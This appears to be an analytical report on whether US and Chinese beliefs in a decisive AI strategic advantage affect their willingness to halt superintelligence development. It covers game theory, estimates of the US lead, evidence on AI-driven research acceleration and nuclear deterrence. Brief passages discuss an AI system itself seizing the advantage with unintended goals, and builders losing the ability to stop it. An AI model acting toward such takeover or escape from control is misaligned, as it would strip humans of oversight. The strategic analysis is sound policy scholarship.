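# Belief in a decisive strategic advantage and states' willingness to halt superintelligence development

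## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and what would a halt stop?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about AI that would greatly exceed human performance in nearly all cognitive work. Bostrom had in mind any research project that might build such AI first, but some officials, laboratory heads and strategists now apply the idea to the United States and China. Belief in such an advantage, even if mistaken, could affect whether the two countries agree to stop before either builds superintelligence. A government that expects to gain permanent dominance has a reason to refuse, while one that fears the other side's dominance may want the agreement badly or may race harder.

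Here, the leader is the state more likely to reach superintelligence first, and the trailing state is its closest rival. By the measurements available in late 2026, the United States is the leader and China is the trailing state. A halt is an agreement between states to stop developing AI towards superintelligence, temporarily or indefinitely. Without a halt, the two continue in an open race.

### Bostrom's argument

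The idea is older than the book. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces it to the writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted a point after which self-improving machines would overturn human affairs, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, who warned that such a change might take only days or hours. Both influenced Bostrom. In a 2005 article, "What is a Singleton?", he considered a permanent world government that AI would make possible. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, and a decisive strategic advantage would allow a project to set one up.

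EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, points out that the domination in the definition may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps including safety from any present or future attack. Whether a capability is enough also depends on the period, since weapons that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 would conquer little today. An AI system could wipe out humanity without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage if it destroyed itself in the same attack.

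Bostrom's argument that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage rests on the speed of the takeoff, his term for the passage from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The outcome depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the front-runner's head start. Suppose the front-runner begins its takeoff seven months before its nearest rival. If the takeoff lasts three weeks, the front-runner has superintelligence for more than six months before the rival begins, which is enough time to block the rival for good. If it lasts twenty years, the two takeoffs overlap almost entirely, and the rival can copy, recruit, spy and find allies. A moderate takeoff could lead to either outcome.

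Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. His main reason, as summarised in *Superintelligence 6*, a set of online notes on the relevant chapter, is a crossover point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, so progress speeds up as it gets smarter. *Superintelligence 6* calls this one of the most controversial arguments in the book and does not accept it. People who expect gradual progress disagree about whether it rules out a decisive strategic advantage. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) responds to the common objection that sudden jumps are unlikely and that a front-runner would face close competitors who could combine against it. It offers historical analogies in which gradual change still left one side on top, but concedes that this is at best one argument among many.

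Bostrom's book allows that the AI system itself might hold the advantage and act on goals that nobody intended, whereas a state that seeks the advantage assumes it will keep control of what it builds. If the builders can no longer direct or stop the system, building it first does not give the state the advantage.

### Three claims that travel together

People who speak of a decisive advantage from AI usually claim that AI will improve itself, that this will widen the leader's margin, and that a wide margin will bring dominance. Each of these claims can be true even if the next is false.

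Even full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do all the research that produces better AI systems, need not widen the leading state's lead. The trailing state can automate its own research too, and results leak, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If each American advance reaches Chinese laboratories within months, faster American progress speeds up China's progress as well. Whether the gap grows depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next and on how much of the gain the leader can keep to itself.

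Even if the gap grows until the leader's systems are years ahead, to dominate, the leader would still have to turn better AI into power over a state that does not want to submit. Against a rival with nuclear weapons, this is a military and political problem, and benchmark scores are not evidence of whether the leader could solve it. The claim about dominance could also be true even if the claim about self-improvement is false, because a state might build a commanding lead with more chips and money while human researchers do all the work.

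People often treat evidence for one of these three claims as evidence for all of them. For example, proof that AI writes most of a laboratory's code supports the claim about self-improvement but not the claim about dominance.

### A halt that delays and a halt that removes the prize

Two agreements could both be called a halt and have opposite effects on the leader. In the simplest kind, the United States and China stop all large training runs for three years, inspect each other's data centres, and then resume. If nothing else changes in those years, the United States starts again about as far ahead as it was. The agreement gives safety researchers more time, but it doesn't change who is ahead or remove the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage.

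The alternative is a halt under which nobody can gain a decisive strategic advantage. It would have to last indefinitely, or until both governments had agreed on how to build superintelligence without either dominating the other. It would also have to cover more than large training runs, because a state that kept improving its algorithms or stockpiling chips during the halt could end it with a bigger advantage than it had at the start.

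Let *p* be the chance that the leader wins an open race, and *c* the chance that it reaches dominance despite a halt. If a halt only delays development, *c* may stay close to *p*, and the leader gives up little beyond waiting. If a halt prevents dominance, *c* falls towards zero and the leader gives up everything it expected to gain from winning. For the trailing state, a delay keeps it in second place and protects it only until the agreement lapses, whereas preventing dominance removes the threat. Real proposals would fall between these two kinds of halt, and arguments about whether a state would accept a halt are often disagreements about which kind is being proposed.

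Part of the American debate is about slowing AI development rather than halting it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China, since unrestrained Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* discusses this passage. Pacing of this kind does not require China's agreement, but it uses up the lead, so Amodei also wants the lead to be as large as possible.

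### Deadlock, prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Game theory has three standard models of two states deciding whether to halt. In the tables below, each state ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each cell is the leader's ranking and the second is the trailing state's.

In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer a mutual halt to an open race, but each would do best by continuing while the other stops.

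| Prisoner's dilemma | Trailing state halts | Trailing state continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader halts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Leader continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The leader does better by continuing, whatever the trailing state does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the trailing state halts, and 2 rather than 1 if the trailing state continues. The same is true for the trailing state, so both continue and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they halted. Promising to halt does not help, because each side would gain by breaking its promise. Inspections help if they expose cheating early enough for a penalty to outweigh the gain.

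The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Trailing state halts | Trailing state continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader halts** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Leader continues** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this game, neither state wants to cheat on a halt that the other is keeping, because each prefers a mutual halt (4) to cheating (3). The risk for each state is that it halts and the other does not. If the numbers measured real quantities rather than rankings, each state would halt once it thought the other more likely than not to do so. Each therefore needs assurance that the other will halt, which inspections can provide without any threat of punishment. Some writers call the game a trust dilemma for that reason.

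One unwilling side is enough to cause deadlock. In the table below, the trailing state has stag hunt preferences, but the leader would rather race than accept a mutual halt.

| Deadlock | Trailing state halts | Trailing state continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader halts** | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Leader continues** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

The leader continues whatever the trailing state does, and the trailing state, knowing this, continues too. Even perfect inspections would not change this, because the leader does not want the agreement even if the other side complies fully. The leader would agree to halt only if the terms or its view of the stakes changed.

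A country can move from one of these tables to another, because its rankings depend on the kind of halt and on what its government believes about its chance of winning, the harm of domination and the risk of losing control. A confident leading state might accept a three-year delay but prefer racing to an agreement that removes the chance of a decisive advantage. A trailing state might reject the delay and accept the agreement.

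### How far ahead is the United States?

Most estimates from 2026 put China between four and nine months behind, counting only released models. Much of the spread comes from differences in method.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. For each day, it measures how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does that day, treating scores within one point as equal. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States. The calculation used models released up to December 2025.

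For 2026, the nearest general substitute for the gap between American and Chinese models is the gap between closed models, which users reach only through the developer's own service, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The two gaps are similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed, though this comparison would miss a closed Chinese model. Epoch AI found that open models were four months behind on average between January and late May 2026. It used a generous rule, under which an open model has caught up with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. With the same data, the gap became six months when Epoch required a strictly higher score. Open models also trailed by an average of eight points, which amounts to nearly seven months of progress, since Epoch finds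 that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

Epoch gives two reasons to think the true gap is larger. Open models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and leading closed laboratories do not always release their best systems. The second reason matters more for a theory about self-improvement, because a laboratory could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

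In a separate comparison in April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, to be about eight months behind the frontier on a suite of benchmarks. This comparison also covered only publicly released models.

Hacking ability is closer to military power than what most benchmarks measure, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most detailed tests of it. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from mid-2026, two Chinese models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, the better of the two, GLM-5.2, matched closed models four months older. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack unaided, it got only as far as a model nearly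 seven months older. These networks had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results probably underrate them slightly. AISI also cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and against assuming that open models will repeat the large jumps that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

That second caution soon looked justified. In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. A difference in success rates does not convert into months, but a later Epoch analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), puts the newer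 GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

Other reports describe near parity. Caixin Global (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% between the two countries' top models, from Stanford University's *2026 AI Index Report*. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on a single benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. Bloomberg had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year. Only three of the 15 models in the LiveBench ranking were Chinese, however. These percentages and the gaps in months can both be correct. When the best models all score near the top of a test, a few points may represent many months of work, and a single benchmark may happen to suit one model.

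By late November the gap between American and Chinese models looked large again on a broader index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and the tests it added disadvantaged Chinese models. The article's figure of nine months is a projection of what might follow from tighter chip controls and defences against distillation. The article also gives six to seven months as a general gap in intelligence, but this appears to be Barry's figure for cyber tasks alone.

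All of these numbers describe the output of models. They leave out the chips available to each country and how well its armed forces could use what its laboratories produce. Qian examines several inputs that people cite as hidden Chinese strengths and finds most of them weak for this purpose. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but advanced chips and memory limit its computing power. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to slow down, and none of them had a clear answer.

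## How could self-improving AI turn a lead of months into a lasting one?

A six-month lead would matter more if AI sped up AI research. The leading state would get faster research first, use it to build better AI, and speed up again while its rival still worked at the old pace.

### The feedback loop

Building a leading AI model takes engineering, such as writing code and supervising training, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how its model Claude took over parts of this work. Until 2023 the staff wrote the code themselves. Early chatbots then supplied snippets, later versions edited whole files, and current ones run code for hours and pass tasks to other AI agents.

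Each of these steps lets the same staff run more experiments. The experiments lead to better training methods, which produce a more capable model on the same chips, and that model does more of the work on its successor. Under full recursive self-improvement, AI would do all of this work without people. Anthropic says that it has not reached that point and that the outcome is not inevitable.

In the influential *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, consider what "intelligence recursion", or AI research that needs no people, would mean for states. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. With 10,000 copies, a developer would have the labour of a million researchers. They then suppose that all this labour speeds up AI progress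 only tenfold, which would still fit ten years of development into one.

According to this argument, the first state to achieve a recursion, in which AI improves itself, might stay ahead for years or indefinitely. That prospect would tempt governments to accept a high risk of losing control, and rivals would be expected to sabotage the project. This explains why a state might want a recursion, but the tenfold speedup in AI research is an assumption, and whether research would really accelerate that much remains open.

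### What six months are worth

Suppose the two states follow exactly the same path, with the leader six months further along it. The leader then stays six months ahead, because the trailing state can always do what the leader could do six months earlier. The growth law determines how much better the leader's AI is at any moment.

Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a leader six months ahead would always have AI that can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival's can. The ratio would be 1.8 with the earlier doubling time of seven months, and 8 with a doubling time of two months. Faster exponential growth therefore makes the ratio larger, but the ratio still stays constant over time.

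Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before: six months, then three, then six weeks. Infinitely many doublings would fit into twelve months, so the formula gives infinite capability at the end of that time. Until then, capability is inversely proportional to the time remaining. The table shows a leader with a six-month lead, on a scale where the trailing state starts at 1.

| Leader's time remaining | Leader's capability | Trailing state's capability | Ratio |
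|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 month | 18 | 2.6 | 7 |
| 1 week | 78 | 2.9 | 27 |

Between the first and last rows, the leader's capability grows about fiftyfold, while the trailing state's less than triples. The race looks close for most of that time. The ratio stays below the 2.8 of the exponential case until the leader is a little over three months from the date, so a modest gap today is poor evidence that the gap will stay modest.

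No real system can reach infinite capability, so the formula must fail at some point. If the leader hit a ceiling one week before the date and the trailing state kept advancing, the leader would still be five times as capable after 22 weeks, but the two would be equal four weeks later. Growth can also slow long before any ceiling. If capability rose by the same amount each month, a leader with twelve months of work behind it would be twice as capable as a rival with six, but after five years it would be only 1.1 times as capable.

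On all these paths the trailing state eventually reaches any given level of capability. The lead lasts only if the leader uses its months of superiority to stop the rival, or if the two stop following the same path. Revenue could make their paths diverge. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for the chips and data to make it more capable still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this economic loop alongside the research loop. If the leader earns more at each stage than its rival does on reaching that stage, the lead grows even when measured in months.

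Anthropic made a claim of this kind in its filing for a stock market listing. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) quotes the company's belief that its internal use of Claude is "further strengthening our leadership position". The company was describing itself to investors and had its commercial competitors in mind.

### When does research speed itself up?

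Every improvement in algorithms gives the developer more AI labour from the same chips, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes four months and doubles the AI workforce. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes three months, the third takes 2.25, and all the doublings together, however many there are, fit into 16 months. If each needs two and a half times as much work as the last, they take four months, then five, then more than six, and progress keeps slowing. If the work exactly doubles each time, every doubling takes four months and growth is exponential. The law behind the table is an extreme case, in which ideas get no harder to find.

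Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition that data can test. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. The return to research is the growth rate of that efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so if both triple in a year, the return is 1. Two elasticities complete the condition. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. Acceleration sustains itself, with no growth in chips or staff, when

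return to research × elasticity of research effort to AI capability × elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

If AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, the two elasticities multiply to 1, so the condition is that the return to research exceeds 1.

In fields from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort, which is evidence against self-sustaining acceleration. The historical estimates for software and AI that Cunningham and colleagues cite also fall short of what such acceleration would require, unless better AI itself adds to the research effort.

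Forethought, a research organisation, has published the best-known case that AI could close this shortfall. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Both figures assume full automation and count only gains from better software. If progress were three times as fast as it has been recently, a six-month lead would amount to 18 months of progress at the old rate. If it were ten times as fast, the same lead would amount to five years.

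Davidson and Houlden build these estimates from four quantities: the initial speed-up when automated researchers start work, the return to software research, how far software is from its limits, and how much efficiency is lost when many copies work in parallel. Nobody has observed full automation, so the estimate of the initial speed-up must be partly guesswork, and the probabilities are better read as informed judgements than as measurements.

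Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious and ask whether the loop sustains itself on present data. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year, which implies that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those points would have to at least double research effort, which works out at about 15% more effort per point. The record so far suggests about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic engineers estimated in a survey that using Claude had made them four times as productive. Meeting the threshold over those 16 points would have required a more than tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is too high. They add that the effect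 of each point has been growing, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon.

The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year across all training techniques. Using that estimate in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself if the 9% figure were right. Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold, and such growth is likely now that laboratories spend heavily on AI coding.

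### Chips, data and people

A million AI researchers would still have to share the available chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If labour and experiments are complements, adding AI labour without also running more experiments soon brings little benefit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), the critics who have examined this most directly, tried to measure whether labour and computing are complements from changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive.

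Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, a laboratory that automated its research without adding chips would find that its gains faded.

Eth and Davidson reply that algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster on the same hardware. This is a fair answer to the worry about experiments, but it is weaker against Gundlach and colleagues, because they question whether past gains would have come without growing supplies of chips.

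If computing power limits the pace of AI progress in both states, neither can pull away suddenly, and their relative progress roughly follows their shares of the world's advanced chips. A chip shortage would therefore favour the United States at present. A compute bottleneck is good evidence against an intelligence explosion, but a lead that rests on chips could still last for years.

Human input is also a bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reported that Anthropic's AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for it. Setting up and supervising AI accounted for 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. Anthropic expects human review to limit progress if Claude writes code faster than staff can check it. Automation would remove this limit only if developers were willing to give up human review.

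Data may also run short, and self-improvement may speed up only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mostly in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. Even in those tasks, the acceleration could be brief. Software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast, and AI might exhaust the easy gains while the hard ones still require people. A state could then have a huge lead in optimising code but only a small one in everything else.

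### How a rival can catch up

The worked example unrealistically assumes that the trailing state does all its own research. If it stole the leader's model weights (the numbers that training produces), it would reach the leader's position almost at once, and the ratio in the last row of the table would be 1 instead of 27. The trailing state would still need enough chips to run the model, and it would have to steal again as the leader advanced.

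Imitation can also limit the lead. Suppose a rival can always reach half the capability of the leader's released models by distilling them. Those models can then never be more than twice as capable as the rival's, however capability grows. The leader can escape this limit by keeping its best models private, but it then gives up some of the revenue that would have paid for more chips.

The rival also learns from published papers and from staff who change employers. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a large share of the top researchers in an American superintelligence project would have to be Chinese nationals. The rival might learn less in these ways as AI takes over the research, since laboratories have reasons to publish less and fewer people would know how the newest methods work.

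Most of these channels have been open throughout the recent race, and the leading models have stayed close together on some measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American companies, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, were within 25 points of one another. Anthropic had 1,503 points and Alibaba, the best Chinese company listed, had 1,449. By the usual chess rating formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to Alibaba's about 58% of the time. Leads can also grow. The best closed model was 0.5% ahead of the best open-weight one in August 2024 and 3.3% ahead in March 2026. Popularity with voters is also a poor guide to skill at AI research, the ability that matters for self-improvement.

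### Has the loop begun?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic found that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of the year (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, September 2026). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. In its November filing, the company reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

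OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, though without the starting share it is hard to know how much computing this is. All of these figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster models improve as a result. Anthropic itself warned in June, when the increase in code was only eightfold, that lines of code overstate productivity.

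Tests of research skill are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a less well-defined project, Claude agents looked for ways a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents' solution did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

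Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses AI risks, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied on a similar survey. It concluded that it could learn little from the results because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and its own research had found that people are bad at judging how AI affects their productivity.

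The loop depends on whether models are improving faster, and the evidence on this changed in November. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises this as requiring that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that automation be a plausible cause. In August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. It then gave METR eleven weeks inside the company to examine the claim. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

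METR's finding is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, because METR saw internal models and data that outsiders had not. But the low end of the range is well short of a doubling, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but parts of that analysis are secret too. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, believes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic said in its own filing that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

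A twofold speed-up could be a single step from one exponential path to a steeper one. For the feedback to sustain acceleration, the growth rate would have to keep rising without extra chips or staff. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that AI must have accelerated the research work by far more than double, because diminishing returns and shared computing offset much of the gain. If so, the twofold speed-up is also evidence of how strong those limits are. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback with a reproduction number like the one for epidemics, where improvements compound across generations of AI if the number exceeds 1. In that model, the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid while it is still below 1. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation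 leads to superintelligence within a year. About one year of faster progress at one company is too short a record to establish that it will compound.

A rival might not notice the start of such an acceleration, because it would appear first in unreleased models. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise, although the participants disagreed about how likely it was.

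The lag between American and Chinese models offers a rough check on whether the leader is already pulling away. If Chinese laboratories were six months behind in October 2025 and kept to the old pace while the leader's doubled, the lag would grow to nine months by October 2026. The Chinese laboratories would make twelve months of progress in that year. The leader had already made six months of that progress by October 2025 and would make the rest by January 2026. The 2026 estimates range from four to nine months and show no clear upward trend. They are more consistent with Chinese laboratories also speeding up when their models reach the level at which American progress sped up. The lag would then stay at six months, but those six months would contain twice as much progress as before. The estimates also leave out unreleased models, and METR's evidence included three that were better than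 any Anthropic had released.

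## Could such a lead be used to dominate a nuclear-armed rival?

Even if one state pulled years ahead in AI, its rival would still have nuclear weapons. Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on the second strike, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. As long as China keeps that ability, the United States would risk losing cities if it tried to impose terms on matters Beijing considers vital. Writing in Lawfare in March 2025, Goldstein and Salib argued that the most important strategic question about advanced AI is whether it breaks nuclear deterrence, not who develops it first.

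Some people who expect dominance assume it would extend to nuclear-armed rivals. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that billions of automated scientists would quickly get through decades of military research. States with superintelligence would then hold "complete dominance over those who don't". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race, likewise assumes that whoever first controls such AI dominates absolutely and that the loser has no credible second strike.

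The model also covers an ordinary nuclear standoff, and that part shows how reliable a first strike would have to be. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys every enemy weapon before the victim can fire. Leaving aside the cost of the attack itself, striking pays only if

value of winning > damage from retaliation × (1 − π) / π.

If the chance of avoiding retaliation (π) is 90%, trying to dominate a nuclear-armed rival is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than a ninth of the damage retaliation would cause. A government that considers retaliation 200 times as bad as winning is good would need π to be above 99.5%.

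A lead in AI might raise π, or make retaliation harmless, in several ways. Better sensors might find all of the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, so that the leader could destroy them at the same time. A cyber attack might cut the links between the rival's government and its nuclear forces, and missile defence might stop whatever the rival launched. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Hendrycks giving new missile defences and transparent oceans as examples. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists similar fears but notes that not all analysts share them. The leader might also avoid fighting and let its economy grow until its rival's hardly mattered.

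### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

The political scientist James Fearon argues against the military routes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He starts from Thomas Schelling's idea that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945 a small country had little hope against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

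Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the issue may outbid a stronger opponent. So an AI-driven economic boom or a far better conventional army would not be enough to conquer a nuclear state. That would require AI to enable either a strike that destroys the rival's whole arsenal or a near-perfect defence against it.

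A disarming strike must hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps have to work, and automating the human ones only adds more hardware and software that can fail. Operators of a complex system like air traffic control can watch it run every day and fix what breaks, but nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success. A simulation would rest on unchecked assumptions. He also cites Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which argues that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be too hard for any computer, and that decoys can make the problem arbitrarily harder.

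Small chances of failure add up quickly, as a rough calculation (not Fearon's) illustrates. Suppose the attacker must destroy 300 launchers and has a 99% chance against each, independently of the others. It would destroy them all only about 5% of the time. With a 99.9% chance against each, it would succeed 74% of the time, and the prize would still have to be worth more than a third of the damage from retaliation for the attack to be worthwhile. Real failures would not be independent, since one unnoticed flaw in the tracking software could spare a whole class of weapons.

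Fearon thinks the effects of hacking would be temporary, although it looks easier than hunting submarines. An attacker that disabled a rival's command system would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. States already keep their nuclear systems partly cut off, physically, from outside networks and could isolate them more rigorously. They could also protect radio orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes.

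Perfect defence seems to him even less likely. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel part of the way in orbit can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheap. A state that lost faith in its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy territory, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes, or release underwater drones near enemy ports. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence. The defender would have to stop all of these weapons, including types it had never seen.

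Fearon accepts that he can't rule out every imaginable capability, and he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the officers who control nuclear weapons or the leaders who command them. But he argues that if a technology could do anything physics allows, racing to get it first would make little sense, because people could not trust even their own government with it.

His argument is strongest in explaining why a leader who wasn't confident that a disarming strike would succeed would hesitate to launch it, even if it might work. It is weaker on whether the trailing state could respond in time, because nearly every countermeasure he lists takes time, and he assumes that state will notice the danger soon enough to adopt them. He accepts that AI could make a first strike against today's forces more promising, and expects this to set off dangerous and costly efforts to restore the balance.

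### Could cheap weapons tip the balance?

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that an attacker must prevent the victim from firing on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons. In his view, these tasks have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker cannot afford to defend itself against retaliation. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's price stays the same, building interceptors makes sense.

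Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. His evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending and administration 21–22%, and he considers most of this to be intellectual work that AI could do. The remaining 31–51% pays for production, including materials and technicians. If AI made all the research and administration free, costs would fall only two- to threefold, so a tenfold cut would also require production to become 68–80% cheaper. Pimpale points out that many components are expensive for reasons other than their materials. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand.

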